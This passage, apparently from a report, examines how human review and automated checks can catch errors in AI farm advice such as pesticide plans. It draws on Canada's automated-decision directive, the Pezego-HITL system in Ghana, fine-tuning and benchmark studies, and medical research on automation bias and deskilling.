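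A model's internal signals may also indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. It also describes a way to read that signal and adjust the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A provider could try this, but a cooperative that rents a commercial chatbot usually has no access to the model's internal workings.

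None of these tests covered pesticides, so the exact figures may not carry over to farming. Still, the results suggest that low stated confidence is a good reason to add a review or move a plan up the agronomist's queue, but that high confidence doesn't justify skipping a review the hazard list requires.

### Canada's four levels

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has sorted federal systems that make or support official decisions, such as whether to grant a permit, into four impact levels. A system's level depends partly on how reversible its effects are, and it determines what people have to do.

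| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | the system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | moderate, probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | as for level I |
| III | high, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | people take part at defined points, and a person makes the final decision |
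| IV | very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | as for level III |

Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft wording, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps the division between levels II and III and adds detail. At levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. At levels III and IV, they must also review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the 2023 text, still describes levels III and IV as requiring defined human involvement and a final decision by a human.

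People can therefore veto outputs at levels I and II, while outputs at levels III and IV need their approval. The duty to review for accuracy helps prevent rubber-stamping. The European Union's data protection supervisor takes a similar approach in its checklist (EDPS, 2026), recommending more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepting lighter methods where it is low.

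The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments use to find a system's impact level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards. If a system earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool lowers its risk score by 15%. A system that starts with 58% of the risk points can therefore finish at about 49%, which moves it from level III to level II and removes the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

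The points would also fit farming badly. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, carry 55 points. Questions about impact carry 52, and reversibility is only one of the subjects they cover. A spray-planning system that scored zero on data and the maximum on everything else would reach 67%, or level III, however permanent the damage it could do. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the level. When harm could be irreversible, it would be safer to choose the highest-scoring option.

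The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the directive to administrative decisions by about 97 federal institutions, so it would not have covered Wu's chatbot. Within those limits the directive applies broadly, including to a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an official. Having an official make the final decision doesn't exempt a department from the assessment.

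The scheme also gives one level to a whole system, which suits software that makes the same kind of decision every day. A farm chatbot answers questions about flowering dates and herbicide mixtures in the same conversation, so a single level would send either everything or nothing to the agronomist. A farm rule would need to set levels by type of request. Checks on the whole system are still useful. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to examine any system at level II or above, and such experts could find out before launch that a chatbot recommends soybean herbicides for sesame.

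### Rules for high-risk farm questions

*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for adapting Qwen3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, to farm advice. It sorts questions by type and classes as high-risk those about pesticide doses, disease diagnosis, food safety, eligibility for government programmes, extreme weather and spending on farm inputs. Its handling rules cover five areas.

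| Subject | What the model should do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide use | cite labels, standards or official material, and remind users of local rules | recommend off-label doses or unclear mixtures |
| Disease diagnosis | offer possibilities, ways to check them and advice to confirm locally | give a definite diagnosis from text alone |
| Fertiliser and investment | point to soil tests, crop stage and local conditions | promise a particular yield or profit |
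| Government policy | explain the text, the responsible authority and the dates | decide whether someone is eligible |
| Food safety | answer cautiously and refer users to regulators or professionals | help anyone evade the rules |

The Chuzhou plan would have broken the pesticide rule. A model following the rule could not have recommended the product without finding a label that listed sesame. Li and colleagues say they did not train or test any models, so it is unknown whether a trained model would follow the rule. They offer the protocol for others to try.

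Under the protocol, the system first detects that a question is high-risk. It then retrieves documents, checks whether they are sufficient, writes an answer, refuses or refers the case to a person where necessary, and keeps a log. The sufficiency check matters most for sign-off, because if the documents pass, a high-risk answer can reach the farmer without human review. Checking documents is better than relying on the system's stated confidence, because another person can look up the cited label. But the system may retrieve the label for soybean and treat it as sufficient for a question about sesame, without alerting anyone.

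When the evidence is insufficient, the protocol lets the model express uncertainty or recommend consulting a local expert. In either case, the farmer can still spray without an expert's approval.

The list of high-risk subjects is also too broad to serve as a list of outputs that need approval. A farmer who gets a wrong answer about a subsidy can usually correct the application, unless the deadline has passed. Under the formula, the agronomist would usually need to approve herbicide plans for a growing crop, but not answers to most policy questions. The protocol logs high-risk questions, refusals, cases with too little evidence and the results of human review, which would help a cooperative decide which outputs need approval. If the cooperative also checked a random sample of the answers that nobody had reviewed, it could begin to estimate its own error rate for each type of question.

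## Automated checks on farm advice before an expert sees it

Software can stop some bad plans before they reach the cooperative's agronomist. If a plan names a product, a crop and a dose, a program can compare them with the official registration and reject the plan when they don't match. That leaves the agronomist more time for plans that need judgement. How much this helps depends on which errors the program can recognise and whether anyone still reads the plans it passes.

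### From a farmer's question to a checked draft

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, describe a system of this kind for Ghana. Farmers photograph pests with the Pezego app, the system writes advice, and extension officers check it. "HITL" stands for "human in the loop". The process has six steps:

1. The system turns the farmer's report into separate fields, such as pest, crop, growth stage and district.
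2. It searches for advice that an officer has already approved for a similar case. If it finds a close enough match, it sends that advice and skips the remaining steps.
3. Otherwise, it queries a regional pesticide database for records that fit the fields.
4. A language model writes a draft from those records, with instructions to recommend no chemical outside them.
5. The same model, under a different prompt, acts as a critic. If the draft breaks a rule, the critic returns an error code and instructions for a rewrite.
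6. An officer approves or edits the draft, and the system stores the result for reuse.

The paper's sample case is an outbreak of fall armyworm, a caterpillar, on maize near the town of Ejura. The sample draft recommends an insecticide, lambda-cyhalothrin, at 150 ml a hectare. Under its prompt, the critic must confirm that the product is on Ghana's pesticide register, that the dose is safe for the crop's growth stage, and that the draft complies with regional bans, such as those protecting water sources. None of these three checks covers weather, although the case includes a forecast of rain within 24 hours, which can wash a fresh spray off the leaves.

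Checking a dose requires knowing the product's strength as well as the volume. If one brand contains 25 grams of active ingredient per litre and another contains 50, a 150 ml dose delivers 3.75 grams with the first and 7.5 grams with the second. The database therefore has to list individual products with their strengths, and the draft has to name one of them.

A database query could have stopped the Chuzhou plan at the third step. A search for herbicides permitted on sesame should not return fomesafen, so the model would have had no record on which to base the recommendation. The critic alone might have missed the error, because its first instruction is only to check whether a pesticide is on the register, and fomesafen is legal in China. One of the critic's error codes covers products not approved for the crop, which suggests that the system checks this too. But the prompt doesn't cover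 mixtures or the method of application. The database would need a field for the method, and the critic a rule about it, to distinguish aimed spraying from spraying by drone.

The critic is also a language model, so it can miss violations. Ordinary code that compares the product, crop and dose with a table is more reliable for this check. The code can also reject any plan without a matching record and refer it to a person.

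Every check relies on the fields from the first step. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) report on five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, most of which translate farmers' questions into English before answering them. In one case, a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" became "mosquitoes" in English. Translation software also turned some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice into "money". A system that mistook one crop for another in this way would check the product against the wrong label, even if it had identified the product correctly.

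Translation can also introduce errors after the check. These services typically translate the finished English answer back into the farmer's language, and some then read it aloud. If the dose changes at that point, the farmer gets a different dose from the one an officer approved in the English draft. It is therefore safest to check the translated text that the farmer will receive.

### Reusing approved answers

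Pezego's second step determines how much advice skips the later checks. The system scores each stored answer against the new case:

*s* = 0.6 × location match + 0.4 × text similarity

The system measures text similarity by converting descriptions of the crop damage into lists of numbers, which are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings. The score is zero unless the crop, pest and growth-stage category all match. The system reuses the stored answer if the score is at least 0.83.

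| Crop, pest and stage match? | Location match | Text similarity | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.84 | reuse |
| yes | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | new draft |
| yes | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.82 | new draft |
| no | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | new draft |

When the location matches fully, a text similarity of 0.575 is enough. That is a loose requirement, because such measures capture the topic of a sentence better than its details. "The farmer has already sprayed" and "the farmer has not sprayed yet" can score as very similar. The score also has no separate term for the weather or the number of pests, although both go into a new draft. The system might therefore take advice that an officer approved in a dry week and send it to another farmer the day before a storm.

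In a test on 1,240 simulated cases, the system reused stored advice for 739, or 59.6%. Li, Yuan and colleagues say that it serves these answers immediately, without drafting new advice or running the critic, and that officers verify recommendations before farmers receive them. For a reused answer, this seems to mean only that an officer once approved it for another case. If so, officers approve new drafts, but most of the advice goes out without an officer checking it for the case at hand.

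There is a reasonable case for reusing advice that an officer has approved for a similar farm. An officer who reads the same armyworm advice for the fiftieth time will probably find nothing new. For a farmer who would otherwise get no advice, reused advice is also likely to be better than buying sprays from a local shop without any, as 24 of the 36 Ghanaian farmers the team surveyed had previously done.

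One wrong approval can reach many farms, and a correct one can go out of date. The paper describes how officers' edits improve the stored answers, but gives no rule for withdrawing an answer when a product loses its registration. The cooperative could reduce both risks by repeating the registration check each time it reuses an answer, and by sending its agronomist a random sample. It should also tell the farmer that the agronomist approved the advice for an earlier case. In the survey, 34 of the 36 farmers agreed that knowing an officer had checked their report made them trust the advice more, so a "verified" label on reused advice would gain that trust even though no officer had checked the advice for their case.

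Reuse also makes the system faster. With the critic but no reuse, the slowest 5% of answers took at least 28.6 seconds, compared with 12.9 seconds for the full system. This helps only farmers who get an answer without waiting for an officer. Before the app, 21 of the 30 officers surveyed said they usually took 2 to 24 hours to give a recommendation, and saving 16 seconds makes no difference to a wait that long.

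### One broken rule fails the whole answer

The team's main measure is the *policy alignment rate*, the share of answers that obey every rule:

alignment = average of (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ) over all answers

Each *c* is 1 if the answer follows a rule and 0 if it breaks it. Suppose the four rules cover registration, crop, dose and growth stage. A plan that is wrong only about the crop scores 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.75, even though the plan could kill the whole field. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a test of plant-disease advice, uses a similar principle. Its safety score is 0 out of 5 for any answer with an unsafe claim, such as the wrong class of fungicide.

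The share of answers that pass every rule depends on how many rules there are. If answers obey each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 94% will pass three rules but only 82% will pass ten. The *Pezego-HITL* paper gives examples of its rules but not the number applied, so its scores are useful for comparing versions of that system but not for comparing it with other systems.

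The team compared five versions, first with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and then with a 9-billion-parameter open model based on Qwen3.5. In text retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages.

| Version | Alignment, GPT-5.4-nano | Alignment, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| With text retrieval | 0.71 | 0.53 |
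| With database queries | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| With a critic | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Full system, with reuse | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Database queries brought the largest single improvement for both models, probably because a query can require the crop to be sesame, whereas text retrieval may return a similar passage about soybean. Collis and colleagues warn that text retrieval is "not a full safety mechanism", since the system can retrieve the wrong passage or the model can add something false to the right one.

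At 0.94, about 74 of the 1,240 answers still broke at least one rule. Many of those violations might do little harm, but if one in six would destroy a crop, 1% of the answers would be seriously wrong. That is slightly above the 0.9% at which expert review paid for itself in the cooperative's invented example. An automated check this good would improve the agronomist's queue but not replace her.

The paper does not report alignment separately for new and reused answers. If new answers passed as often as those from the critic-only version, roughly 55 of the 501 new answers and 19 of the 739 reused ones broke a rule. Reused answers would then be much safer on average. But they would go straight to farmers, so officers would have a chance to catch only the errors in new answers.

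All these figures come from simulated reports, which the team designed to resemble two growing seasons in Ghana's Eastern and Ashanti regions. Simulated reports tend to be tidier than real ones. If the simulation drew on a limited set of crops, pests and descriptions, it would produce more close matches than real farms do, and the reported rate of reuse would be too high.

### What the officers changed

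A larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-pro, checked whether each simulated answer followed the rules. To test whether it could substitute for an officer, the team compared its results with officers' decisions on 135 drafts from training workshops. The officers had made substantive changes to 19 drafts. The model flagged 16 of those and 2 that the officers had accepted.

The published statistics don't all fit these counts. Five disagreements in 135 drafts give an accuracy of 96.3%, but the paper reports 91.9%, which would require 11 disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, comes to 0.84 instead of the reported 0.77. The recalculated figures make the judge look better, but either the counts or the statistics must be wrong. The sample is also small, so catching 16 of 19 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 62% to 94%.

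The officers' decisions are an imperfect standard for testing the judge. Of the 19 changed drafts, 16 had edits to the product or dose, 9 to safety instructions and 9 to advice on scouting or weeding, with some drafts in more than one group. Many of these edits seem to have added details, such as the names of brands sold locally or the amount to mix in a knapsack sprayer, rather than corrected errors. A draft without a brand name may break no rule, so the judge's agreement with the officers doesn't show that it can detect violations.

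Such edits can still be valuable. Collis and colleagues report a survey of more than 800 farmers in which half of those who had not followed the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. An officer who knows what the nearest shop sells can fix that problem more easily than a national database can.

The officers accepted the other 116 drafts, or 85.9%. Li, Yuan and colleagues count these as correct, but nobody checked them independently, and reviewers tend to accept a finished draft. In the survey, 14 of the 30 officers agreed that they had noticed the AI making a mistake or giving incorrect advice. The paper describes this as mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but the figure is a share of officers, so it can't show how often mistakes occurred.

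A better test would measure both the software and the officers by giving several agronomists the same drafts, some with planted errors, and comparing their decisions with the product labels.

### Facts from expert-corrected answers

Digital Green, a non-profit that works on farm advice, has put more effort into establishing the right answers. Its chatbot, Farmer.Chat, retrieves text from selected farming documents and has handled over 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach, *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on specialised examples.

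Four agricultural experts corrected chatbot answers to farmers' questions from Bihar. Software then split the corrected answers into "golden facts", each a single recommendation with the details needed to carry it out. One fact gives the first dose of urea for transplanted rice as 60 kg a hectare, 21 days after transplanting. The 11,966 answers yielded 110,723 facts, about nine per answer. The experts did not check every fact, but serious contradictions between facts went back to them.

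Two experts independently scored 20% of the answers. If their scores differed by more than one point on any of five scales, such as accuracy or safety, a senior agronomist decided. Answers that the experts had already scored made up 10% of the review queue, to show whether their standards had drifted. These repeated answers don't measure how many errors a reviewer misses, because nobody planted known errors in them. The experts agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses. They agreed less often on questions such as organic versus chemical treatment, where more than one answer can be right.

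An automated check can compare doses with a reference because experts largely agree on the correct doses. Where competent agronomists disagree, software that enforces one answer would reject good plans.

The golden facts also provided a way to score the models. *Recall* is the share of golden facts that appear in an answer, and *precision* is the share of the answer's facts that match a golden fact. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini on the expert-corrected material raised recall from 26.2% to 50.3%, but precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%.

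Singh and colleagues consider this a good trade, because leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than including something slightly imprecise. That is plausible for questions about fertiliser. With herbicides, though, one extra recommendation can kill the crop, as fomesafen did in Chuzhou. Fine-tuned models also produced about 40% more facts per answer, so the number of unmatched facts rose by roughly 80%. An unmatched fact may be true, but a careful reviewer would have to check it.

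A version trained on a mixture of 130,000 expert-corrected and machine-generated examples avoided the loss, with a precision of 66.2% and a recall of 43.8%. A version trained on an intermediate mixture of 62,000 examples had a recall of only 23.6%, below that of the original model. More training data therefore does not guarantee fuller answers, and the cooperative would have to test each new version before using it.

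The team also looked for contradictions, such as an answer that gives 5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water where the golden fact gives 0.5 ml. On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 1.4% for fine-tuned models and 3.2% for the originals. That is about three contradictions against six, too few to establish a difference. The method can find contradictions only on points the experts have covered, so it would not flag a recommendation to use fomesafen on sesame if no golden fact mentioned it.

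This gap is most likely to affect rare questions. About 20% of question types account for 70% of what farmers ask, and the experts concentrated on those, though they also gave some priority to unfamiliar topics.

Fine-tuned models can also give outdated pesticide advice. Singh and colleagues note that approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years. A cooperative can withdraw a product from a database by editing one record, but a fine-tuned model may keep recommending it until someone retrains the model. It would be safer to use fine-tuning for stable knowledge, such as when to irrigate, and to look up pesticide rules each time.

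### Tests of newer models

Much of the older evidence on farm chatbots is now mainly of historical interest. The review *Advancing site-specific disease and pest management in precision agriculture* (2025) lists an early *Nature Food* study that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for extension advice. *AgriEval* (2025) tested 51 models on questions from Chinese university agriculture exams. A version of GPT-3.5 answered 34% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, answered 63%. Developers have since replaced both models.

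*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tests pesticide advice directly, using a Bengali benchmark built from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. Its treatment questions cover pests, diseases, herbicides and fertilisers. Each model answered once without the source text and once with the correct text supplied.

| Model | Correct, from memory | Correct, with source | Unsupported chemical content, from memory | Unsupported chemical content, with source |
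|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 51.7% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.7% | 54.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 49.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 1.7% | 5.5% |

An answer counts as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match the source, so many of the others were incomplete rather than dangerous. The unsupported content is more worrying. It appeared in 4% to 7% of answers across the six models tested, even when the model had the right text. A system that always found the correct label would still need to compare the finished draft with that label.

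LLaMA-3.1-8B produced more unsupported content with the source than without it. Reza and colleagues observe that evasive models make specific claims more readily once they have some text to work from. A low error rate can therefore mean that a model rarely makes specific claims, and the rate may rise when developers make the model more helpful.

Their own fine-tuned model had a related problem. It answered general farming questions better than the other models, but an exploratory test found that fine-tuning had made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests. The benchmark also includes 16,896 questions that omit something essential, such as the crop, and the right response is to ask for it. A farm system needs to refuse unsafe requests. It also needs to ask for missing details, because it can't begin a registration check until the user names the crop.

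None of the models tested was a current flagship, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The scores are a better guide to the small, cheap models that a free farming app might use. A cooperative considering a newer model can also use the scores to decide which errors to test for.

Even a perfect registration check would miss a wrong diagnosis. Disease, insects, drought and a lack of nutrients can all produce similar symptoms, so a model could recommend a fungicide that is legal for the crop, at a legal dose, when the leaves are yellow from a lack of nitrogen. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on real plant-health questions with photographs. The models could enlarge the images, search for similar cases and look up treatments before they answered. GPT-4o, another AI model, scored their answers out of 4 for agreement with the expert's. Google's Gemini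 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, did best with an average of 2.63, and no other model exceeded 1.72.

Luo and colleagues scored the search for evidence separately from the final answer, because a model can reach the right diagnosis after a poor search or collect good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. The agronomist would also benefit from seeing the evidence the model collected, because a plan can pass checks on product, crop and dose even if the plant doesn't have the disease the plan is meant to treat.

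## How often reviewers catch AI errors

The cooperative's agronomist has to catch the errors that automated checks can't recognise. The review formula assumed that she would catch 70% of the serious ones, but that figure was invented. Researchers have measured real rates in medicine, where they can give doctors cases with known answers, make the AI's advice wrong on some of them and count how often the doctors follow it.

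### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and gave each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

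| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, even in the most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a larger gap between experience levels. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, though each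 group contributed only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without.

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never read the images without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may have been hard to read regardless of what the AI suggested.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

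The same readers coped better with false alarms. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, while still judging the marks they could see. A spray plan that leaves out a necessary warning may be dangerous in the same way, because the agronomist sees nothing on the screen to question. The Chuzhou plan, by contrast, listed fomesafen where a reviewer could see it.

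Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less visual searching on the missed cancers, at 0.44 fixations a second against 0.47. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the drop in detection to this difference. A 6% difference seems too small to explain it alone. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided that the AI was right not to flag it.

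### Doctors given flawed chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

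Doctors offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors offered flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the three cases where it was flawed. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the flawed advice.

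In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

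That 65% overstates the catch rate because it leaves out cases that the doctor had also got wrong. The published counts imply 44 such cases, and the doctors corrected none of them. They finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, or 34%.

| Study | Wrong AI outputs | Right without the AI | Right after wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | not measured | 20–46%, depending on experience |
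| Taib and colleagues | 14 missed cancers in 60 cases | 71% | 39% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | 3 of 6 | not measured | about 62%, estimated |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 | 52% | 34% |

These figures are all below the 70% catch rate in the cooperative's example. At a catch rate of 34%, review would be worthwhile only if more than about 1.9% of plans were seriously wrong, up from 0.9% in the example.

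Doctors may defer to AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the comparison covered the notes as a whole, and it can't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

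All these reviewers were doctors, and an agronomist might do better or worse. The Ghanaian officers' edits come from farming, but nobody had established which drafts were wrong, so the edits don't give a catch rate. An agronomist would probably miss label errors less often than the radiologists missed cancers, provided she checked the label. When she has to make a diagnosis, her task is much closer to the doctors'.

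### When people and AI do worse together

Chanda's results also show that reviewers can lower overall accuracy. The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of the cases where the AI was wrong, but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistaken answers. The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the doctors who used it.

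This is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies. Their measure was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

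| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The losses came in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone. One of the pooled experiments found both a loss and a gain using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

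The pattern is the same with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two was better alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small. The studies also vary so widely that the averages can't predict any particular case.

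*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study of 101 American doctors. AI help improved the doctors' management plans, but doctors with this help still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. More than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' own advice were also omissions.

Approving a spray plan is a decision, and current models may already know more about herbicides in general than many agronomists. An agronomist's review can still be worth paying for, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while some mistakes over irreversible actions cost far more than others. If her reviews followed the pattern of Chanda's doctors, she would lower the share of correct outcomes by blocking 67 good plans and stopping only 31 ruinous ones. But at the prices in the cooperative's example,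 stopping the ruinous plans would save $620,000, far more than the combined cost of blocking the good ones ($134,000) and reviewing all 736 (about $96,000).

### Why AI helped in Swedish screening

The results of the largest trial in this literature look far more encouraging. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

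The percentages depend on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next one is due:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. There were 1.55 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity with AI was therefore 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, since the fall in interval cancers could be chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, although sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers alone.

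These results are compatible with the failures that Taib and colleagues found. The Swedish trial measured a whole screening programme, in which the AI was mostly helpful, whereas the reader experiments concentrated on cases where it was wrong. In an invented example, radiologists alone find 71 of 100 cancers. An AI marks 85 of the 100, and with its help the radiologists find 90% of those but only 39% of the 15 it missed. They find a total of 82, even though they have become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

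The workflow also differed. The Swedish AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those scoring 10 while one read the rest. This cut the reading workload by 44% and reserved the second reading for the examinations most likely to benefit. The radiologists searched the images themselves, as usual, with the AI pointing out places to look, rather than approving a finished answer. In a farm version, the agronomist would diagnose the field herself and use the AI to pick out cases for a colleague to review too.

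Training is a less convincing explanation, because AI errors misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of AI training, and misled the British readers despite their long experience. Dratsch's radiologists did have less practice with the tool than those in the Swedish trial. They had ten practice images, all with correct suggestions, while recruitment for the Swedish trial ran for about 20 months of routine screening, which gave radiologists time to learn how the tool behaved.

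### Rare errors and fading skills

Experiments with only a few dozen participants need many AI errors to get a result. In the studies above, the AI was wrong in 12% to 50% of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to examine how an unusually high number of cancers affects radiologists. Half the women in their set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the Swedish trial.

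Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if their eyesight and knowledge stay the same. Suppose the agronomist is suspicious of 90% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. If 30% of all plans are bad, 89% of her suspicions are justified, but if only 1% are bad, that share falls to 15% and most of her investigations confirm that the AI was right. After a few months, she may reasonably start to let doubtful plans through. At 20 plans a day and a 1% error rate, she would also see only about one bad plan a week, too few to keep in practice. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where making a model more accurate can make reviewers more likely to miss its remaining errors.

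A reviewer may also become worse at the underlying work. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to detect polyps. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648), according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

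The fall is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the centres. Endoscopists who had done 2,000 procedures are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in the study's roughly seven months, so a loss of habit or attention seems more likely. An editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

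The practical worry for the cooperative is that its agronomist will read AI plans all year and no longer write any. She could keep writing some from scratch, which would also give her plans to compare with the AI's.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

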